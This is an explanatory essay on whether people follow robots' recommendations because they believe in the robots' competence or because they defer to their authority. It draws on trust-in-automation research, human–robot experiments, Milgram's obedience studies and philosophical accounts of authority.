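# Why people follow a robot's recommendations: belief in its competence or deference to its authority

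## What it means to follow a robot's recommendation

A person follows a robot's recommendation when they make a decision, the robot recommends a different one, and they switch to what it recommended. Researchers in human–robot interaction and in human factors, which studies how people work with machines generally, often use this sequence to study trust because they can count how many people switch, although the count doesn't show why those people switched.

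Suppose a customer in a hardware store wants to hang a shelf and picks up a packet of 6 mm wall plugs. The store's assistance robot asks what they are for and recommends the 8 mm ones, so she swaps her packet for those. She may believe that the robot knows more about wall plugs than she does. She may have no idea what it knows, and follow its recommendation because the store has put it there to tell customers what to buy. Or she may want to end the conversation, or think that two millimetres aren't worth arguing about. She would leave with the 8 mm plugs in each of these cases.

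A customer who follows a store robot's recommendation because she believes in its ability is showing competence-based trust, the willingness to rely on a machine because one believes it can do the task well. This trust depends on perceived competence, or how able she thinks the robot is, and she may be mistaken. If she follows the recommendation because the robot represents the store, she is deferring to authority, which means doing what a source says because of its standing or role, whatever one thinks of its ability at the task. If an equally knowledgeable robot that belonged to nobody in particular made the same recommendation, a customer moved only by competence would still follow it, but one moved only by authority would not.

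Belief in a robot's competence can be hard to distinguish from deference to its authority. A customer might reason that no store would station a robot among the wall plugs unless it could give good advice about them. In that case she takes the robot's role as evidence of its ability, so her motive is still trust in its competence.

### How experiments record a reversal

Psychologists studied human advisors by having participants give an opinion, see an advisor's opinion, and then revise their own, well before anyone used this sequence with robots. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies, describes it as the usual laboratory procedure. Researchers have since adopted it to study artificial intelligence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how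 people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants decided first, then saw the advice, and then could change their answer.

Without a record of the person's first decision, a match between the advice and the final answer is ambiguous. The person may have accepted the automated aid's output blindly, or ignored it and reached the same judgement alone. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* raises this problem with simple agreement rates. With that record, the experimenter can look for a reversal, where the person changes their first decision to match the machine after it disagrees.

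Experimenters differ in the total against which they count reversals. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, define a switch rate as the share of disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's suggestion. Raees and Papangelis describe a switch fraction more loosely, as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. If a robot disagrees with eight of someone's twenty decisions and she reverses four, she has switched in 50% of the disagreements but only 20% of all decisions. If she also keeps the twelve answers on which they already agreed, her final answers match the robot's 80% of the time.

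Where the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way, and researchers compute a weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A customer who guesses that her shelf will carry 20 kg, hears 40 kg from the robot and settles on 25 kg has moved a quarter of the way to the robot's figure, so she has given its advice a weight of 0.25. When she is choosing between two packets, she can only switch to the robot's choice or keep her own. If they disagree and one of the packets is correct, there are four possible outcomes, because the robot may be right or wrong and she may switch or not. Raees and Papangelis take the names in the last column from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues.

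| First decision | Robot's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right (reversal) | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (reversal) | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (no reversal) | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right (no reversal) | Correct self-reliance |

These names grade the outcome. A deferential customer and a convinced one can both land in any row.

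In the laboratory studies of this procedure that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, the advisor is normally anonymous, has no past or future relationship with the participant and holds no position over them, so rank can have little effect on the answer. Participants usually cannot decline to receive the advice, but nobody supervises them while they consider it. A robot that an experimenter has introduced and that speaks in the room may reintroduce some of the social pressure that the anonymous design excludes.

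### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Much of this research uses the definition of trust from a 2004 review by the human-factors researchers Lee and See. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is needed only when both conditions hold, so a customer who can see for herself which plug fits the hole doesn't need to trust the robot, and neither does one who loses nothing if the shelf comes down.

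Lee and See borrow a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Trust is an attitude in this model, and reliance is the observable behaviour of using a machine's output. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Lee and See therefore warn against treating trust as a behaviour, since this confuses the effects of trust with those of workload, self-confidence and other influences on reliance. Deference to authority fits easily into their model, as it can lead someone to intend to follow a recommendation without any belief about the machine's ability.

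Trust in this sense also involves more than a belief in competence. One of the older definitions that Lee and See collect includes the expectation that others will put one's interests above their own. The customer might be sure that the robot is competent to advise on wall plugs but still not trust it, because she suspects that it steers people towards the more expensive packet.

Conversely, people can rely on a machine they trust little or not at all, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust." For example, a customer may doubt the robot and buy the 8 mm plugs anyway.

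Overtrust is harder to define, because researchers use the word for both an attitude and an act. Lee and See define it as poor calibration, meaning trust that exceeds what the system can do. Spillner and colleagues describe it as accepting incorrect AI recommendations. In the behavioural sense, the one that experiments can score, overtrust is relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. The word is misleading in that sense, because someone who follows a bad recommendation out of deference counts as overtrusting the robot even if she judged its ability correctly.

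### Recommendation, request and order

A robot in a hardware shop can recommend 8 mm wall plugs to a customer, ask her to move her trolley, or order her to leave the aisle. The recommendation is a claim about which option is better, and she can check it against what she knows about walls. The request is for her to do something, which she may refuse to do. An order also demands an act, but the speaker's position entitles them to be obeyed, so refusing breaches a duty.

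Social psychologists distinguish yielding to a request from obeying an order partly by the kind of authority involved. In *Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) separate authority based on expertise from authority based on position in a hierarchy, and they associate the hierarchical kind with obedience, the subject of Stanley Milgram's well-known experiments. In everyday English, "authority" can mean either kind. "An authority on wall plugs" is an expert, and following one for that reason is competence-based trust. Deference to authority is therefore a rival explanation only if it means deference to position. Cialdini and Goldstein add that expert influence comes from qualities of the person who exerts it, such as credibility, whereas hierarchical influence comes from a social structure outside that person. The same would hold for a robot, since any rank it had in a store would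 come from the store.

The grammar of the sentence does not determine which kind of influence it has. "I would recommend the larger ones" can function as an order if the speaker has power over the listener, and "take the larger ones" may just be advice from someone in a hurry.

### Two meanings of compliance

Studies of robots often report "compliance", a word with two technical meanings that grew up separately.

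In human factors it began with alarms. In 2004 Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off; reliance, in this narrower use of the word, means refraining from action while it stays silent, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* spells out. Later authors extended compliance to cover recommendations as well as alarms. One formal version, which Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, take from research on reminders for clinicians, compares two probabilities:

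P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and not S)

Here A is the required action, N means that the action is necessary, and S means that the warning system is in use. Under this definition, people comply if they take a necessary action more often with the system than without it. If they take it less often, they show reactance, meaning that they push back against the system. The definition compares how often people act and does not include their motives.

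In social psychology, compliance means going along with a request. Cialdini and Goldstein allow the request to be implicit, but the person must recognise that someone is urging them to respond in a certain way. Boos and colleagues build on a similar definition, and their framework assumes that the person is free to refuse. They also require the person to have perceived and understood the robot's cue and consciously decided to follow it. Compliance can also mean responding to an alarm, as when a driver brakes at a warning light, even though nobody has asked her to.

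Following a talking robot's recommendation fits both meanings. The customer who takes the 8 mm plugs has acted on a decision aid's output, and she has also given in to something that spoke to her and waited for an answer. A compliance figure from an experiment with such a robot could measure either kind of following.

### Why compliance cannot stand in for trust

Many researchers use compliance as a measure of trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available measures, classes both compliance and reliance as "behavioral trust" and treats a faster response to an alert as a sign of greater trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, defines reliance behaviour as the behaviour that results from trust. Under that definition, reliance without trust cannot occur, so an experiment cannot test whether trust causes reliance.

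Others in the same field reject treating compliance as trust. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, stress that compliance and reliance are terms for observable behaviour and imply no psychological cause. They still favour measuring behaviour, because designers who want to predict and manage what people do with a machine can work with observed acts more easily than with a hidden attitude. This is a fair reason to measure compliance, but it doesn't show that compliance is a measure of trust.

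Suppose an experimenter gives the store's robot a manager's badge and more customers then switch to its recommendation. The badge may have raised the robot's standing without changing any customer's opinion of its ability. An experimenter who scores switching as trust must report that the badge increased trust, without finding out whether it changed those opinions, which the experiment should have tested.

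Compliance carries some information about trust, but how much depends on how often people would comply for other reasons. Suppose nine in ten people who believe in the robot's ability would reverse a decision on its recommendation. If nine in ten people who defer to its position would too, a reversal leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. If only three in ten of the deferential people would, a reversal triples the odds in favour of belief. However, nobody can estimate these rates without first sorting people by motive.

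Researchers can ask people directly why they followed a recommendation, but the wording matters. According to Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, participants typically agree when a researcher suggests that they complied because they trusted the system. To avoid suggesting an answer, their own studies asked "Why did you comply?" They also argue that an act can indicate trust only if the person felt at risk and free to choose. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and concluded that experiments often omit some elements of trust, such as vulnerability, and so risk measuring something else. One drone experiment used a less direct method, having people rate their own ability and the robot's at the same task to see whether the ratings correlated with how often they reversed their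 decisions.

### Why the cause matters

The two explanations call for different remedies. If customers follow a poor robot because they overrate it, they need to know how often its recommendations turn out well, which kinds of wall it gets wrong, and how likely this recommendation is to be right. The aim is what Lee and See call calibration, which means matching trust to what the machine can do. This information doesn't help a customer who already suspects that the robot is wrong but takes the 8 mm plugs because it represents the store, since an error rate would only confirm her suspicion. She needs it to be clear that the robot is only advising her, that the decision is hers, and that she can refuse without explaining herself. That would do little for a customer who believes the robot is an expert, because she doesn't want to refuse.

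Even while a robot is right, it matters whether people follow it because they believe it is competent or because they defer to its authority. Those who believe in its competence have a reason to stop once it makes visible mistakes, while those who defer have no such reason until its authority changes. For example, a shop assistant whose manager counts how often staff overrule the robot could know its mistakes well and still hand a customer the 8 mm plugs it recommends.

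## Following because the robot is believed to be able

A customer who swaps her wall plugs because she thinks the store's robot knows about them is acting on a belief about its ability. Research on trust between colleagues separates this belief from other grounds for trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting it to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They argue that this willingness depends on how people see the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the skills that give the party influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is how much it wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit, and integrity is keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable.

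Any of these three can be high while the others are low. A mentor may know the company thoroughly but tell others about the mistakes a junior colleague confesses. A kinder mentor may not know whom in the company to speak to. Mayer and colleagues therefore treat all three as grounds for trust rather than as trust itself.

Competence-based trust rests only on belief in the robot's ability, and that belief must be why the person follows the robot. A shop assistant who is sure that the robot knows about wall plugs, but follows its recommendation only because his manager checks, is not following it out of competence-based trust.

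Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers only parties that seem to act of their own will, so it fits a robot awkwardly. Ability is easy to apply, since a robot can be good or bad at choosing wall plugs. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, because a customer who suspects the robot of pushing the more expensive packet probably distrusts the store rather than the robot.

### How belief in ability should show itself

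If a customer follows the robot's advice because she thinks it is competent, she should follow it less after seeing the robot get things wrong and more after seeing it get things right. She should follow its advice on wall plugs, where she has reason to think it is competent, but not automatically on paint. If she comes to believe it is not competent to advise on wall plugs, she should stop following that advice unless she has some other reason.

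These predictions assume a fairly consistent person. Someone who follows the robot on paint as well may be deferring to it, or may just have overestimated how far its knowledge extends. Mayer and colleagues preferred "ability" to "competence" or "expertise" because they wanted a term tied to the task and situation. Their example is a technical specialist whom coworkers trust with an analysis but not with a first call to an important customer.

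People may trust a robot with tasks it hasn't been shown to do well. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) suggests that people apply to technology the same global trust they extend to one another. This trust works tolerably well between humans, because a good tennis player will probably manage at badminton. But a robot that does one task impressively may fail at a similar one that looks just as easy to a human.

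### What the Godspeed intelligence scale asks

The difference between general intelligence and ability at one task matters for measurement, because a common way of finding out how able a robot seems asks only about the general kind. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, assembled five short scales for robot developers and called them the Godspeed questionnaires. For perceived intelligence, people rate their impression of the robot from 1 to 5 between the words of each pair:

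- incompetent – competent
- ignorant – knowledgeable
- irresponsible – responsible
- unintelligent – intelligent
- foolish – sensible

The score is the average of the five answers. None of the pairs is about a specific task, so a customer could give the store's robot a high score for its conversation and still think it incompetent with plasterboard. The scale also doesn't measure how she rates her own ability, so the score cannot show whether she thinks the robot is better at the job than she is. "Responsible" is also closer to integrity than to skill.

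Bartneck and colleagues support the scale with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. In three studies, alpha was between 0.75 and 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.7. People therefore answer the five pairs consistently, but they might do so because they are reporting one broad impression of the robot. Bartneck and colleagues also advise using the scores only for comparison, such as between two versions of a robot. An average of 4 does not mean that people think a robot is good at anything in particular.

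A competence rating measures how competent people think a robot is, which can change while its actual competence stays the same. In an experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper, participants rated its competence at 3.79 out of 7 when it had a name, a voice and gestures, and at 3.35 when it showed its answers on a tablet. Its record of right and wrong answers was the same in both versions.

### Experiments that change how able a robot looks

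That experiment, which Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, mainly tested whether a better performance produces more trust. The researchers showed 155 people a one-minute online video of a shell game. A human player hid a small object under one of three shells and shuffled them, and Pepper guessed where it was. Over four rounds, the robot guessed right three times in some videos and once in others. Three correct guesses are weak evidence of skill, since a robot picking shells at random would get at least three out of four right one time in nine.

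People who saw the robot's better record rated its competence at 4.18 out of 7, compared with 2.90 among those who saw the poorer record. Anticipated trust, the expectation that the robot would give good answers when one was unsure, was 3.03 against 2.10 on a seven-point scale. The partial eta squared was 0.145, so the robot's record accounted for about 14.5% of the variation in anticipated trust after setting aside the other factors in the design. Ratings of trustworthiness were 3.23 against 2.70 on a five-point scale, with a partial eta squared of 0.102.

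Christoforakos and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect ran through perceived competence, a method called mediation analysis. The better record raised perceived competence by 1.27 points, and each of those points went with a further 0.28 points of anticipated trust. Apart from rounding, multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that ran through the belief:

total effect (0.93) = effect through perceived competence (0.35) + remainder (0.58)

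Perceived competence accounted for a little over a third of the effect on anticipated trust. The rest does not indicate deference, because guessing shells correctly gave the robot no rank. The competence scale may have missed part of what people believed, because it covered general qualities such as "confident" and "efficient" and did not mention shells.

Perceived competence fully mediated the effect of the robot's record on its rated trustworthiness. This is odd, because the trustworthiness scale measured whether participants thought the robot was truthful, unbiased and honest, and skill at finding hidden objects has no bearing on honesty. Participants seem to have formed one favourable impression of the robot that influenced all their answers. Mediation analysis cannot rule this out, because the researchers assigned the robot's record at random but could not assign participants' beliefs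 about its competence.

In a second study, with 157 people, the robot appeared to know the right shell in every video but either helped a human player or deliberately misled him. The helpful robot scored 3.37 for trustworthiness and the malicious one 2.22, a much larger difference than the guessing record had produced. Anticipated trust differed less, at 3.40 and 2.90. People who believe that a robot knows the answer can still distrust it, as the distinction between ability and benevolence implies. Participants did not have to act on the robot's advice in either study.

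Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 participants to imagine being on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Participants first watched a video of the robot preparing food either successfully or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. For each day of the safari, they chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days, long enough for the cat to die if the participant didn't check.

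At first, people who had seen the successful demonstration rated their trust at 6.5 out of 10, and those who had seen the unsuccessful one rated it at 3.5, a very large effect (eta squared = 0.536). After a week of the robot working properly, the ratings were 7.6 and 6.8, so experience had narrowed the gap from 3.0 points to 0.8. Average trust across all participants rose from 5.0 to 7.8 in three weeks, then fell to 3.4 after the robot's failures. Trust based on competence should respond to evidence in this way. Deference to authority can hardly explain the pattern, because a cat feeder has no authority over its users.

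The demonstration changed participants' decisions less than their ratings. It made no significant difference to how often they checked or to how many cats died (64% after the good demonstration, 52% after the bad one). Weekly checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 over the first three weeks and rose only to 2.6 in the week of the failures. The rise was small partly because participants saw the feeding results only on days when they checked, so those who stayed in the jungle had no warning. Many may also have skipped the drive because it was dull. The checks alone would not have shown the demonstration's effect on belief.

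### Why a strong correlation is weaker evidence

In *Ick bin een Berlina*, Kühne, Herbold and colleagues (2024) report a closer link between perceived competence and trust than the shell-game videos produced. They showed 120 German speakers a video of a small humanoid robot describing a Picasso painting in either standard German or the Berlin dialect. Competence ratings predicted trust ratings, with standardised coefficients of 0.63 for the robot speaking dialect and 0.65 for the robot speaking standard German. In each group, they accounted for about 40% of the variation in trust.

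However, the dialect did not change how competent the robot seemed (3.78, against 3.83 for standard German) or how much people trusted it (4.59 against 4.72). The link between perceived competence and trust therefore comes entirely from differences between participants who watched the same robot. People who like robots may rate them highly on both scales, and people who already trust a robot may judge it competent as a result. The shell-game experiment found a smaller effect but gives better evidence of cause, because participants were randomly assigned to see the better or worse performance.

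Performance also mattered in other studies. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports an experiment with delivery and information tasks in which success quickly raised trust, failure sharply lowered it, and apologies only partly restored it. A meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, summarised in *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, ranks factors related to the robot above those related to the environment or the person. The robot factors include appearance and personality as well as performance, so the ranking does not isolate competence.

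### When manner makes up for poor performance

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more awkward result. Eighty students each took turns with a robotic dog to search for cubes that held the key to a code. The dog either found useful cubes or mostly failed to. It also either followed the student around, celebrating successes and hanging its head at disappointments, or kept its distance. The students then worked on nine picture puzzles, each with a missing shape to find. The dog stood beside the answer it recommended for each puzzle, and five of its recommendations were wrong.

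The dog's record with cubes affected how often students followed its wrong answers on the puzzles, which suggests that trust was not strictly specific to the task. This happened only when the dog had been aloof. Students followed an aloof, incompetent dog less often, but an attentive dog that had searched badly had about as much influence as a competent one. The interaction between competence and attentiveness was significant (p = 0.035), while competence on its own had no significant effect. The students gave no answer of their own before seeing the dog's, so some matches may be mistakes they would have made anyway.

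The questionnaire results cast more doubt on the concept. Manor and colleagues measured "cognitive trust", meaning the belief that a robot is reliable and capable. When their test statistics are converted to partial eta squared, attentiveness accounts for about 31% of the variation in this measure and competence for about 8%. The dog's attentiveness therefore had a larger effect than its competence on a scale meant to measure belief in its ability.

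In interviews, some students inferred that the dog was capable: "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is." Their trust was still competence-based, though it rested on poor evidence. Others said the dog made them feel they could count on it even though it was not always right. That is closer to what *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* calls relation-based trust, in which people accept the robot as a trusted social agent.

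Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*. Their 59 engineering students used either a robot arm that fetched coloured cubes or a mobile robot that searched a maze for letters. The students rated a correct but strict robot above a polite one that made mistakes. Each student tried all four combinations of manner and correctness, which made the errors easy to compare, whereas each student in the dog experiment met only one version. The errors were also more obvious in the polite condition. The polite arm let students choose a colour and then brought the wrong one, while the strict arm offered no choice and brought cubes in an awkward order. The two experiments suggest that manner can substitute for competence when people have little to compare the robot with, but neither tested that directly.

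### When a respected institution vouches for the robot

Suppose a well-regarded hospital puts a robot in its pharmacy to recommend painkillers. A visitor who has never seen the robot work reaches for ibuprofen, but switches to paracetamol when the robot recommends it. He explains that a hospital like this wouldn't have a robot that got such things wrong. He has competence-based trust, like the customer who takes the robot's place in the store as a sign of its skill, but his only reason for believing the robot is competent is the hospital's reputation.

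Few people can test a robot's knowledge of painkillers for themselves, so it is reasonable to rely on others' judgement. But a good opinion of the hospital is not enough. Mayer and colleagues say that credible reports from others help build a reputation for integrity, but that someone of high integrity may still lack the skills for the job. The hospital's reputation supports the visitor's belief only if the hospital has checked the robot's advice on painkillers, or chose the robot on the word of someone who had.

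One way to find out why he follows the robot would be to tell him that it was a gift from its manufacturer and that nobody at the hospital has tested it. This leaves the hospital's reputation and the robot's place in the pharmacy unchanged. If he had been relying on the hospital's judgement of the robot's skill, he should now hesitate. If he carries on as before, he is probably deferring to the hospital's standing itself. He might also insist that somebody must have checked. If no such news can change his belief, it no longer responds to evidence and may be a justification he has found for deferring.

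The customer reviews in the cat-feeder experiment are a milder case of second-hand evidence. Just after reading them, people with good reviews rated their trust at 4.35 out of 7, and people with bad ones at 2.40. By the start of the safari, when everyone had also seen the demonstration, the gap was only 5.3 against 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after a week of direct experience it was no longer significant. The reviews mattered less as participants saw more for themselves. But customers who write reviews have no authority over anyone, and the effect of a hospital's endorsement might last longer.

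## Following because the robot holds authority

A customer who swaps her wall plugs only because the robot represents the store would have taken 10 mm plugs if it had recommended those. She is responding to the robot's role, so what it recommends matters little to her. She may still think her own 6 mm plugs were right. Deference to authority usually looks like this, but it has limits, and she would presumably refuse if the robot recommended buying forty packets.

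The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who defines obeying someone as "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it." The entry distinguishes theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, from practical authorities, which give people reasons to act, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit. The robot has only offered an opinion about wall plugs, but the customer who defers to it treats it as a practical authority.

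### Reasons that replace other reasons

The most influential account of practical authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He argues that a legitimate authority's directive gives people a content-independent reason to act, which depends on the directive's source and not on what it tells them to do. The reason is pre-emptive, meaning that the directive also gives them a reason not to act on some of the considerations for or against the act.

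The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a manager who has authority to assign tasks. An employee may think a different task would be more efficient, but the manager's instruction replaces that consideration. It may not replace the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral, because the manager's authority may not extend that far. If the employee weighs the instruction against her own view and decides the manager has the better argument, the manager has persuaded her, and she isn't obeying in Raz's sense.

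People may follow a robot because they treat it as entitled to direct them, whether or not it is. Explaining their behavior doesn't require settling what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, the question Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority*.

French and Raven classified the bases of social power in 1959, and Blass (1999) uses their scheme to analyse obedience in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*. A person has legitimate power over people who believe he has a right to tell them what to do, and expert power over people who believe he has special knowledge. These are close to the two kinds of authority that Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish, one based on position and the other on expertise.

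### What Milgram's participants did

The best-known evidence that people obey instructions they disapprove of comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men for what he told them was a study of memory. Each man was told to give another participant an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The other participant was an accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent.

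If a man hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts, and the other 14 stopped between 300 and 375. Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% would reach 450 volts.

The experimenter could not punish anyone who refused, and he had told the men they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened. Many objected strongly, and some called what they were doing stupid and senseless, yet most carried on. They acted against their own judgement, which is hard to explain if people follow instructions only when they agree with them.

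The figure of 26 out of 40 is one result among many. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment and found that 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6%, reached the maximum voltage. When the experimenter let participants choose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 did, so explicit direction mattered a great deal. Haslam and colleagues also caution that the experimenter often departed from the four prods and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. Researchers who examined this disbelief for Scientific American concluded from Milgram's data and later replications that his findings still stand.

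### Surrendering responsibility or sharing a purpose

Milgram later explained obedience by what he called the agentic state. A person in this state "defines himself as an instrument carrying out the wishes of others," as he wrote in a 1974 book quoted in *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022). Such a person feels responsible to the authority but not for what it tells him to do.

Participants did not behave much like instruments, however. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) point out that participants sweated, argued and tried to talk their way out, because they were listening to the victim as well as the experimenter. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) Haslam and Reicher propose that people continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific project and thought it worth the distress. Psychologists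 call this engaged followership.

Haslam and Reicher's evidence includes how participants responded to the experimenter's prods. Participants tended to go on when he said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he used the last prod, telling them they had no choice. These refusals seem to count against a theory of obedience, since the last prod is the most like an order. But Milgram's experimenter used it only on people who had just resisted the other three, so they may have refused because they were already determined to stop. Haslam and Reicher also cite their own unpublished work on the prods.

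They also report that across Milgram's variants, more participants gave the maximum shock where identification with the experimenter was greater. The measure of identification is indirect, because social psychologists and students judged how strongly participants would have identified with him, and nobody had asked the participants themselves.

Haslam and Reicher also expect less obedience away from a prestigious university. When Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people gave the maximum shock, compared with 26 in the matching version at Yale. But when he repeated that version at Yale with different actors, 20 did, so the move to Bridgeport may have made almost no difference. Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of the setting in their combined analysis.

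Other evidence comes from what participants told Milgram afterwards. One wrote that he was glad to have been of service and hoped the experiments would continue. *Happy to have been of service*, a study of Milgram's archive at Yale, attributes such reactions to the experimenter's skill in convincing people they were contributing to something worthwhile, and argues that the agentic state cannot explain them. But Milgram had already praised the participants for helping science before they wrote. People who have done something unpleasant have good reason to accept a flattering explanation for it, so their letters are better evidence of how they justified the shocks than of why they gave them.

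The two accounts predict different behavior when, for example, a robot at a food bank tells a volunteer to repack a crate. If the volunteer has handed over responsibility, reminding him that he will answer for the result should make him less obedient. If he follows because he cares about the food bank, he should stop once he sees that repacking helps nobody. Following for this second reason is a borderline case of deference. He follows the robot because of its role in the food bank, whatever he thinks of its skill, but he cares more about what it tells him to do than someone who simply obeys.

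### Whether Milgram's experimenter was in charge or an expert

Milgram's results are often used to show that people obey those in positions of power, but the experimenter also seemed to know what he was doing. Blass recounts the critic Morelli's distinction between being *in* authority, by holding a post, and being *an* authority, by knowing a subject. Some philosophers have argued that the participants obeyed an expert on learning and shock machinery, and that we can therefore learn little from the results about obedience to a dictator.

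Milgram at first disagreed. In a 1976 interview he said that he had studied people with a perceived right to control others' behaviour, which differed from medical expertise. Yet one of his participants, an electrical engineer, stopped at 255 volts, and when the experimenter reassured him about tissue damage, he replied that he knew what shocks do. He was challenging the experimenter's knowledge, not his right to give orders. In 1983 Milgram conceded that the experimenter had been both in charge and a presumed expert, and said he would welcome experiments to separate the two.

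Participants may also have trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. To test how much this might matter, the psychologist Mixon read people different descriptions of the procedure and asked how many participants would obey fully. Nobody predicted complete obedience when the description made the danger to the learner clear, but 90% did when it played down signs of harm. Although these people were only predicting what others would do, their answers suggest that some of Milgram's participants could have continued because they believed what an expert had told them.

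Blass showed college students (35, judging by his test statistics) a 12-minute film of a participant who obeyed, stopping it after the 180-volt shock. The students then ranked six explanations of why the man had continued, one for each type of power, with 1 as the most likely.

| Type of power | Why the participant continues | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The experimenter has special knowledge | 2.31 |
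| Legitimate | The experimenter has a right to direct him | 2.40 |
| Coercive | The experimenter might punish him | 2.71 |
| Informational | What the experimenter told him is convincing | 3.23 |
| Reward | The experimenter might reward him | 4.46 |
| Referent | He admires and identifies with the experimenter | 5.86 |

The differences among the top four explanations were not statistically significant, so the students did not separate expertise from legitimacy. The wording made that difficult, because the "legitimate" explanation described the experimenter as representing the authority of science and the "expert" one called him a scientific expert. Both would appeal to anyone who thought that science had impressed the man.

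The low rank for identification seems to be weak evidence against Haslam and Reicher, because that explanation concerned wanting to be like the experimenter. Their idea of sharing his purpose is closer to the "informational" explanation, in which the participant had come to see the study as valuable. Blass stresses that his students were outside observers, judging about thirty years after the event. Their judgments show how hard it is to tell the two kinds of power apart by watching.

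### When standing is a sign of ability

Competence and authority are hardest to separate when people defer to an expert. Linda Zagzebski calls such an expert an epistemic authority, someone whose judgement a person substitutes for her own when she wants the truth about something. In the book that Baril reviews in *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski borrows the structure of Raz's theory. On her account, the fact that the authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had a reason to believe that instead.

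In her view, this is justified by my judgement that I will do better by believing the authority than by working the matter out myself. Even thermometers and satellite navigation systems can be authorities in this sense. A driver who turns left on her navigation system's instruction would have turned right if it had given that instruction instead, and she may not consult her own sense of direction at all. But she doesn't think the device has any right to command her. Someone can therefore follow an instruction whatever it is, and set aside their own opinion, purely because they trust the device's competence.

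Suppose a customer chooses correctly between two packets of wall plugs 70% of the time, a robot does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 34% of cases. If she always switches to the robot's choice when they disagree, she will be right 90% of the time. If she switches in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right only 80% of the time. A customer who cares only about buying the right plugs should therefore switch whenever they disagree, exactly as a perfectly obedient customer would.

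Raz made a similar argument about someone who takes a financial expert's advice on whether to sell shares, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren objects that someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the customer believed the robot only when it agreed with her, and otherwise suspended judgement, she would hold a false belief in 3% of cases instead of 10%, but she would have no opinion in 34%. She can sensibly buy what the robot recommends while undecided about whether it is right. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that it is still disputed whether experts' opinions replace a person's other evidence.

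Keren also points out that the two kinds of authority differ in whether they can create reasons, a difference that is more useful for understanding robots. A government can create a new reason to drive on the left by ordering everyone to do so, whereas an expert can only pass on reasons she already has. The robot cannot make 8 mm plugs fit the wall any better by recommending them, so a customer who wants a secure shelf has reason to take them only if the robot has grounds for recommending them.

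Standing can influence what people do in two ways:

standing → belief in ability → following

standing → following

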